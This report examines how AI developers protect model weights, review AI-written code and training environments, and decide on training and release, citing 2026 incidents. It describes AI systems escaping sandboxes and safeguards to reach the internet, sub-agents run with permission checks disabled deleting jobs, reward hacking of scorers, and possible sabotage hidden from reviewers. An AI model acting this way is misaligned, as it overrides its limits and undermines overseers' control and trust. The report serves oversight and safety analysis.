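Anthropic's ASL-3 protections also limit the speed of permitted traffic. Such a limit has to apply to all outbound connections combined, because the two-terabyte model that would take about 230 days to send through one slow connection could be sent in less than five days through 50 of them.

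This measure affects researchers more than most staff, because they constantly download software packages and datasets. The company has to provide checked internal copies, or it will face a stream of requests for exceptions. Warning signs include a list of exceptions that only grows and a test program inside the cluster that reaches an outside address. It is worse to learn of a gap only after a model has used it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and onto the internet. A review of older records then found other unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next.

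Companies also need to check traffic inside their own networks. Many networks trust any machine that is already inside, so an intruder who takes over a minor server can request files from a more important one. Anthropic now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Typically, each service presents a digital certificate, and the service receiving the request checks both the certificate and whether the caller is allowed to make that request. Without the second check, any service with a valid certificate could obtain the weights.

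Most researchers won't notice this certificate requirement once it works. Infrastructure engineers will, because an expired certificate can stop a healthy system and old services may need rewriting. Anthropic retired legacy configurations and shared internal services as part of the same effort. The simplest test is to send a request without a certificate and see whether any service responds.

### Separating the most sensitive computing

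According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by November 2026 Anthropic had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Someone who breaks into an ordinary research system would then have to break into a second, smaller one with fewer users to reach those models. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

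That extension will be the hard part, because almost every researcher needs to run experiments, compare results and borrow code, while only a limited group needs to handle the weights of the largest models directly. If the restricted cluster is too inconvenient, people will copy their work to an easier one, and sensitive code or training logs may end up outside the restricted one. Separation can also fail if the two clusters share a login system or administrators.

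Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own alternatives, which Claude helps to write. This closes a common route for attackers, who compromise a supplier to get into all its customers' systems. But the new software hasn't had years of public scrutiny, and a misaligned model could weaken the defences it writes. Security therefore depends partly on how well reviewers check the model's code.

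### Keeping logs and investigating them

Without logs, failures can last longer and be harder to explain. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks turned off. The company found out because one of them had deleted a large number of jobs.

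According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, although its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An exemption from logging should be at least as hard to get as access to the weights, and nobody should have both.

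Logging reduces researchers' privacy somewhat and takes up a good deal of investigators' time. When a monitor breaks, the lack of alerts is easy to mistake for a lack of violations, so the security team should regularly stage a harmless violation and time how long it takes for someone to ask about it.

### The hardening drives of 2026

Anthropic tried to do most of this work at once in its April drive, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Setting exit criteria for the roughly 150 reassigned product engineers was a good choice, because a team that returns on a fixed date may leave the work half finished. Anthropic did not publish the criteria in its account of the drive, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

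Mathur reports that Anthropic later moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The November moves accompanied the delay to its next training run.

Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In a passage quoted by Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, he called the number representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The blog's own view is that other companies using Mythos have probably found more. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. If a company fixes 1,800 flaws a month while its engineers and agents introduce 2,000, its total of fixed flaws rises even as the number left unfixed grows. Publishing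 how many serious flaws each new search finds and how long the oldest one has gone unfixed would be more informative. Still, unlike the number of security staff, the ability to find flaws grows as models improve.

At OpenAI, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of an initiative to secure internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. A product executive is well placed to move engineers off product work, but he also has the most reason to want them back, so exit criteria would matter here too. After Reuters asked for comment on its story, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

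A sprint suits access control less well than it suits clearing old flaws, because new staff, servers and agents need permissions every day. Anthropic needed further rounds within eight months of the first, so a company that reassigns staff to this work should probably make part of the reassignment permanent.

Neither drive was designed to make the weights safe from everyone. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. It expects protecting the weights to get harder as new computing capacity arrives from providers with uneven security and attackers' tools improve. The company's stricter checks on customers and its measures against copying a model by training on its answers also make stealing the weights comparatively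 more attractive.

The drives also did not keep every intruder out. In late October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contact information and basic account records.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Controls on weights do very little to stop an employee from recording a meeting. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at the company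 as an engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. No court has decided the case. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" in an email quoted by The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors have argued that the conduct would be criminal whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. On 3 December, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted a judge to revoke his $1 million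 bond. His lawyer says he has complied with the bond's terms.

According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, so the defences around the weights may have worked throughout. Meetings in that room often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments.

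Staff found the device quickly, about two days after its installation. But The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that, in a November filing, prosecutors said the engineer's personal computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. If so, the recording went on for up to a month before anyone found it.

Some useful defences are ordinary. According to the complaint, Alfozan was not authorised to use the room, yet cameras had shown him near it on several earlier dates. Disabled USB ports, regular searches of the room and a lock that opens only for authorised badges would barely inconvenience researchers. Prosecutors also allege that he used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Such a tool should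 answer only from documents that the person asking could already open. Investigators can also review the questions staff ask it, though most odd-looking ones will have innocent explanations, and staff may resent the scrutiny.

### The earlier warnings and the company's reply

Some OpenAI employees had complained about wide internal access since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4.

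OpenAI said the intruder in that hack had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is reassuring about the weights, but it also supports the employees' complaint that too much sensitive information was available to all staff. A spokesperson said that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations, that it invests heavily in defending against insiders and states, and that its recent actions show the security programme is working. The company has restricted access to sensitive work and says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people had told Reuters it previously did not do. The warnings come from anonymous sources, but these changes suggest that they were largely right about access.

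In July, three outside researchers, from the security firm Hacktron AI, also found problems. They used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through them, reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Three people with a commercial AI model are much closer to RAND's second class of attacker than to its fifth. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, at first told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid $6,500.

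In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst there, said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted friends at OpenAI and Stuckey directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500. Pusateri, another OpenAI spokesperson, said the company acts immediately on flaws researchers report. A company that responds slowly or resentfully will get fewer reports, leaving more flaws for attackers to exploit.

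### Access through a contractor

A small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since Anthropic's restricted release of the model in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group used the contractor's credentials, and that Anthropic saw no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

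The group could have used Mythos for hacking without the weights, through an ordinary connection, so a company has to control access to running models as well as to the weight files. The case also shows that a secret address is weak protection, because outsiders can easily guess it once someone leaks the naming conventions behind it. The contractor's credentials should have worked only for the models that the contractor's job required.

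Anthropic's August risk report describes an April incident that may be the same one. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. An instant response would have shortened the exposure by less than half a percent, so earlier detection would have helped far more.

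Vendors can also bring in far more people than a company vets itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and that outside vendors vetted them. A developer that carefully screens its own engineers may therefore rely on much weaker screening for everyone else. It can limit vendors to the models their work requires and issue keys that expire and work only from approved locations.

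### The dispute over speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition forces AI companies to put speed ahead of security. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from America's greatest national adversaries. The employees' accounts fit his view. When two of them warned that tests of new models lacked adequate monitoring, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release date. Pusateri conceded that OpenAI needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some AI development.

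Amodei disagrees with DePue about what a company will do, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He is a chief executive judging his own company, but the reassignments and the training delay are real sacrifices.

Some security measures slow research more than others. Verifying services and blocking traffic mostly take engineers' time, and researchers can work much as before once that is done. Compartments do slow research, and they also restrict the open discussion that helps AI companies recruit. DePue's claim is strongest for compartments and much weaker as an excuse for unlocked meeting rooms or slow replies to people who report flaws.

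A rough calculation shows why a company may still choose too little security. Suppose it leads its nearest competitor by three months, or 13 weeks, and a theft would wipe out the lead. A six-week delay for security gives up nearly half the lead for certain, so it makes commercial sense only if it cuts the chance of that theft by about 46 percentage points. The US government cares more about the lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months. If that lead is nine months, or 39 weeks, the same delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by about 15 points, and a smaller cut is enough if other American companies carry on in the meantime. The calculation treats every week of lead as equally valuable and leaves out the harm a thief might do with the model, which would fall mostly on other people.

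This is a reason to doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, and Amodei doubts it too. He wants legislation to stop companies training or deploying models past set capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would remove much of the competitive penalty among American companies, but compartments would still burden research, and the law would not bind Chinese developers.

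## Reviewing work that AI systems produce

Access controls limit who may change a system, but someone with the right permissions can still add bad code. Companies rely mainly on review to catch that. An author proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and another engineer reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it before it enters the shared codebase. The reviewer looks for mistakes and becomes a second person who understands the change and can answer for it later. Frontier developers apply similar checks to training environments, and their staff approve individual actions that agents propose, such as running a command.

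### How much there is to read

Before Anthropic previewed its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share above 80% for May 2026, and the company's October filing put it at 90%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the filing.

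Part of that last jump may come from a change in counting. The May figure covers lines merged to production, whereas Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that reaches production without human changes. If the later figures include throwaway scripts, some of that code needs little review. Anthropic also warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity. But reviewers still have to read unnecessary lines as carefully as useful ones.

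Suppose an engineer who produced 200 lines of code a day in 2024 now produces 9,000. Reading all of it carefully at 400 lines an hour would take 22.5 hours, and someone who reads twice as fast would still need more than 11. Reading only the riskiest 5%, or 450 lines, would take just over an hour. Anthropic was already describing human review as a new bottleneck when output had grown eightfold.

### Choosing what to read

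A company can respond in several ways. To compare them, suppose that the riskiest 5% of lines contain 60% of serious flaws, and that a careful reader and an AI reviewer each catch 70% of serious flaws, but people wrongly reject a fifth of the AI reviewer's correct findings. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

| Choice | Human time for one engineer's daily output | Serious flaws caught |
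|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 22.5 hours | 70%, if anyone could do it |
| Read the riskiest 5% | 1.1 hours | 42% |
| Read a random 5% | 1.1 hours | 3.5% |
| Let AI review everything, then check its findings | 1.5 hours, for 30 findings at three minutes each | 56% |
| Cut output to eight times the 2024 level and read it all | 4 hours | 70% |

Choosing which changes people review by risk makes good use of their time if the company knows where the risk is. Changes to training code, access rules or monitoring clearly belong near the top of the ranking. But no human reads the changes ranked as harmless, so a deceptive model would hide things there.

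Reviewing a random sample of changes is unlikely to catch any particular flaw, but it shows the company what its other methods miss. It also works well for catching repeated mistakes. If a model makes the same mistake in 45 changes, a 5% sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A company could spend an hour on the riskiest code and ten minutes on a random selection from the rest, which would also test whether it ranks risk accurately.

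Slowing production is the only option in the table that lets a person read everything, and the reading would still take half of every engineer's working day. It would also cut current output by more than four-fifths, so no company is likely to choose it for all its code. It is more realistic for a small part of the codebase, such as the systems that monitor the agents.

Reading the riskiest code and also using an AI reviewer would take about 2.6 hours. Together they would catch 74% of serious flaws if what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses, which is a big assumption.

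People can review some AI work by checking its results instead of reading all of it closely. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Reading 800 fixes closely would be slow, but it is easy to see whether the errors have become rarer, and the result this check measures is hard to fake. However, it doesn't show whether one of the fixes also opened a security hole.

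### How the review of training environments fell behind

Reviewing a training environment is harder in one respect than reviewing ordinary code, because the reviewer has to check whether a model could earn the reward without doing the task. Anthropic has built tools for this since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat its scorers went unnoticed until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. A person still had to rule on each environment the tools flagged.

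In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It had learned to do this in training environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

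By spring, reviewers could no longer keep up with the flags, and Anthropic had discovered that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers try hard to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is really doing. Staff traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time.

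During the month-long freeze that began in April, one group rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification. Engineers who owned environments used the pause to test and repair them. The company also rebuilt the review process from scratch, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. The company flagged environments that made up more than 10% of the production mix. Some allowed cheating, while others had broken tasks or configuration errors.

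A freeze gives reviewers time to catch up, but it does not change how fast they fall behind. If 120 environments arrive each week and reviewers can handle 100, a backlog of 400 grows by 20 a week. A four-week freeze clears the backlog, but then it starts growing again. The new specification and certification process were more important than the freeze because they could reduce the number of bad environments and the time it takes to check each environment.

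Even the new process let some flawed environments through. The tools missed some, and others stayed in training too long because reviewers had dismissed correct flags. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

To find out what these flaws can cause, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

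That is strong evidence that a high concentration of bad environments can make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence about the effect of the few that remain in a mostly sound mix after review. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect filtering contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, but has not established this. After those incidents it again paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

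### Correct warnings that people dismiss

Suppose a company has 10,000 environments and 1,000 of them are flawed, roughly the proportion that Anthropic flagged. A detector catches 900 of the flawed ones, but reviewers dismiss a fifth of those correct flags, so 180 flawed environments go back into use. Adding the 100 that the detector missed, 280 remain. The whole process removes only 72% of the flawed environments, even though the detector catches 90% of them.

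If the company bought a better detector that caught 95% of flawed environments instead of 90%, 240 would remain, 40 fewer than now. Halving the rate of wrong dismissals would leave 190, which is 90 fewer than now. In this example, the company had already found most of the 280 flawed environments that now remain, but had wrongly dismissed the findings.

Careful reviewers can still dismiss correct flags. If the detector also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,000 sound environments, it produces 900 false alarms along with its 900 correct warnings. Reviewers then learn that half of all flags are false, and the engineer who built the environment is usually available to argue that the flag in question is false too. If reviewers clear all 900 false alarms and wrongly clear 180 real problems, one in six of their 1,080 dismissals is a mistake.

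A company can easily measure how often dismissals are wrong by having a second reviewer re-examine 100 of them chosen at random. About 17 will be wrong, a rate very few companies would accept once they saw it. Requiring someone other than the environment's owner to write a reason for each dismissal would probably help as well.

### How attention fades

The same thing happens when people approve the actions of agents. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably safe.

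Anthropic tested how well people spot dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software website, reports that testers faced 1,053 such commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was testing its own product and was about to make the classifier the default, but the gap is large. Fatigue explains only part of it, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

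People seem much more critical when an agent shows them a plan, which they reject 39% of the time. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, although many people must reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. The result still suggests that a company should ask its staff for a few decisions they can understand rather than hundreds they can't.

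Reviewers' habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI agents on public software projects in 2025 (11,429 reviews in total). These people approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. By contrast, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from about 38% in January to 29% in June.

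Reviewers may have approved more because the agents improved, in which case they were right to do so. Yu and colleagues argue against this because comments fell along with resistance, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did. If better agents were the cause, the date should have predicted approval too. But experience and date are hard to separate, since each reviewer gains experience as the year goes on. Nobody measured how many bugs the approved code contained, either. The study makes habituation likely but doesn't prove it.

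Reviewers believe they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each person the same questions about both kinds of change. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If they were still unsure about a change, 43.9% would block it if AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% if a human did. Respondents were also twice as likely to pause a review of an AI-written change because nobody clearly owned it.

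Reviewers have shown less caution about AI in experiments that record what they do than in studies that ask them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports a related experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's job title and whether the author had used AI. The author's seniority biased the ratings, but disclosing AI use did not.

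Labelling code as AI-written probably won't make people review it better, but limiting its size and complexity might. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too many AI-written changes, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. A company can also plant known flaws and count how many of them reviewers find, which would have settled the question that Yu and colleagues had to leave open.

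Managers often expect staff to supervise agents between other tasks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) studied developers who work with coding agents. Most found supervision demanding even when their overall workload fell, and only 20% logged or audited what the agents did. How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the kind of activity. The study recommends that teams agree on which actions need approval and check an agent's actions separately from its code, since an agent can write a good change and also delete someone else's files along the way.

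### Whether AI can review AI

Anthropic's main answer to the bottleneck is to have Claude read every proposed change before it merges. The best case for this comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They took 1,000 changes from 98 public projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The researchers gave AI agents each change without mentioning that a bug existed, then checked whether the bug appeared among the agent's five most important findings.

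The best agent in February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and the best in July found 71.9%. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. An engineer who contributes 9,000 lines a day would submit about 48 changes of 189 lines, the median in the study, and reviewing them all would cost about $140. A company paying AI researchers' salaries can afford that. The agents can work at the same time, and they don't get bored. Relative to people, they did better on severe bugs and worse on problems that make code hard to maintain.

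Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases, which resemble a frontier developer's code. Many of the bugs there could be found only with knowledge of the rest of the system. Agents also did worse on larger changes, which is a problem if an AI writes a lot of code at once. Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer over past changes and concluded that it would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai.

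The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the author. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws will together miss 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% if their mistakes are identical. Practitioners quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that one AI would write the code, another would approve it, and an early error would go unnoticed.

Data from Yang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the bugs that AI misses overlap with those that people miss. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change merged, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs in the sample, so human and AI review together caught 82.1%. That total doesn't measure human skill, because the half came from how the researchers assembled the sample. If the agent had caught 79.6% of the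 missed bugs too, the combined figure would have been about 90%. Bugs that are hard for people are somewhat hard for AI too, although AI still found most of what people had missed.

The overlap is presumably greater between two copies of one model. If the author misunderstands how a library behaves, its copy probably does as well. Yang and colleagues also found agents that trusted misleading descriptions and comments, and when an AI wrote the change, it usually wrote the description too. A company can reduce the overlap by using another developer's model as the reviewer, though this means showing a competitor its code. It can hide the author's description until the reviewer has formed its own view of the change. It can also make the reviewer run the code, since a failing test doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes. The best agent in the study spent less than a tenth of its steps running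 code.

None of these measures fully protects against deliberate sabotage. The changes in the benchmark contain unintentional mistakes, whereas a sabotaging model would choose flaws that it predicted its reviewer would miss. A high score is therefore very little evidence that a reviewer would catch sabotage, although it is good evidence that the reviewer catches ordinary bugs.

AI review also changes what the human reviewer does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted flaws, some working alone and others starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those with the AI review kept 89% of its points and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. They found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Even developers who received a review listing every planted flaw were no faster,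 because they still had to check each point. A modern model would find more flaws, but reviewers' tendency to look only where the tool points may well grow stronger as the tool improves. A simple remedy is to have the person read the riskiest code before seeing the AI's findings.

On public software projects, AI review without people is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among AI-written pull requests with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.6% and people alone 8.1%, though people may have read some without leaving a comment. Maintainers don't seem to trust AI-only reviews much. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Some of the difference may be because people skip unpromising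 changes, but many of the AI comments were also noise.

### Proposals for a minimum of human approval

In 2024 a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Approval is hard to define, because a person who clicks "yes" 200 times a day gives explicit approval each time, even if they review none of the work carefully.

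In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose minimum safeguards, following a two-day workshop with 20 experts. They recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do most of the work. Developers should also be able to detect agents that use computing power for unauthorised purposes, such as a secret training run. People should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it, because a misaligned model could fail to report bad behaviour in another. The other recommendations are to tell governments about new dangers and protect the software from theft.

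The recommendations about understanding and computing power should be in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software researchers and engineers. Anthropic has probably passed that point. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. On that estimate, giving up AI would cut output to a quarter, while losing half the staff would cut it to about half. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, but any gain much above double would meet the definition.

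It is less clear whether the company meets the recommendations. According to Rai, it told investors that Claude is increasingly automating evaluations and safety audits as well as writing and reviewing code. Such reliance needs a compelling justification. It is also hard for employees to keep understanding their work when agents do it. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

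A workable standard might require people to approve each important experiment or training run, rather than each line of code. The approver would have to explain what the run is meant to change, what evidence supports its safety and what result would stop it. People seem to handle plans better than streams of small requests, so this would put their attention where it is most useful. But it would leave the details to AI, and any sabotage would be there, so a company would still need people to read the riskiest code, especially the code that trains and monitors models.

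Outsiders have no way to know how much of this reading happens. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how. This would help regulators judge how far a bad change could spread before anyone saw it. Companies may object that disclosure would reveal how they work or invite criticism. The paper suggests that they publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors.

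The proportion of AI work that people review could be misleading if a company published it without explaining how the reviews were done. A developer that requires a person to click "approve" on everything could report 100%, while one that carefully reads the riskiest 5% and has AI check the rest would have to report 5%, even though it might well catch more flaws. If the public sees only this number, companies will be under pressure to raise it with cursory approvals. They should also have to publish how many planted flaws their reviewers catch.

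## Deciding whether a model may be used or released

For each new model, a company has to decide whether to begin training it, whether its own staff may use it, and whether outsiders may use it. Reviews of code and training environments supply evidence for these much larger decisions.

Evidence about a model improves as it moves towards release, but the pressure to continue grows too. Before training, developers can only forecast what the model will do. Before internal use, staff can test it but haven't yet used it in their work. By release, they may have used it for months, but the company has already spent most of the money and customers may be waiting.

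### Beginning a training run

Anyone making the case for a training run has to estimate how capable the model will be, usually from smaller runs and the previous model. They also need to show that the cluster can protect the weights of a model that capable and that reviewers have cleared the training environments. According to Mathur, before using a significant new algorithm in training, Anthropic now also assesses whether it can still monitor a model built with it. Researchers know the most about a run but also most want it to start, so the security team should prepare the part about the cluster.

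Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development plans when they approve a risk report. These reports appear every three to six months, so one approval may cover several training runs. Between reports, the officer approves "relevant" development decisions, and also makes judgement calls on interpreting the policy.

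OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the decision to test results. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could create a new kind of severe threat, must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that work on safeguards at every stage of training had become more urgent because of this finding and a test in which OpenAI's models had broken into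 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI acted on a doubt instead of waiting for proof, as a company should when its tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. eWeek also reported, however, that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework. The existing one dates from April 2025 and probably needed replacing, but a company that rewrites its rules while a model awaits approval will be tempted to write rules that the model can pass. OpenAI had released Astra by the autumn.

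*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pause that summer lasted several weeks and OpenAI's lasted two weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Whoever approves a training run can make it more predictable by writing down in advance which test results would stop it. This matters because stopping gets more expensive every week. Returning to an earlier saved copy of the model may lose less training than people expect. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in February, it lost only three days.

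### Letting staff use the model

To approve internal use, a company needs results from behaviour tests, a list of the systems the model will be able to reach, and a check that its monitors work on this model. The alignment and security teams can prepare all of this before anyone else gets access.

Anthropic does much of its written checking after it has decided to use a model. It has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating AI research, than any model it has already analysed in public. Its next risk report must then discuss how it made the decision to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. If the 30,000 agents on its main platform all switched to a new model, they would do about 2,500 years of continuous work in those 30 days. The 30 days begin only when the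 company makes its determination, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

In its written policy, Google DeepMind (2025) went further by extending its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced ability in AI research. A safety case is a written argument, open to assessment by others, that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Staff must make this argument before deployment, but which deployments need one depends on what the company counts as large-scale.

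OpenAI's framework also covers misalignment during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed this but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hardly ever specified how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI has withdrawn at least one model it had approved for internal use, the long-running model that kept getting past its restrictions. Transformer reports that the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private but got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Staff regained access once the safeguards had improved. No law required OpenAI to do any of this. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this hurt its own research.

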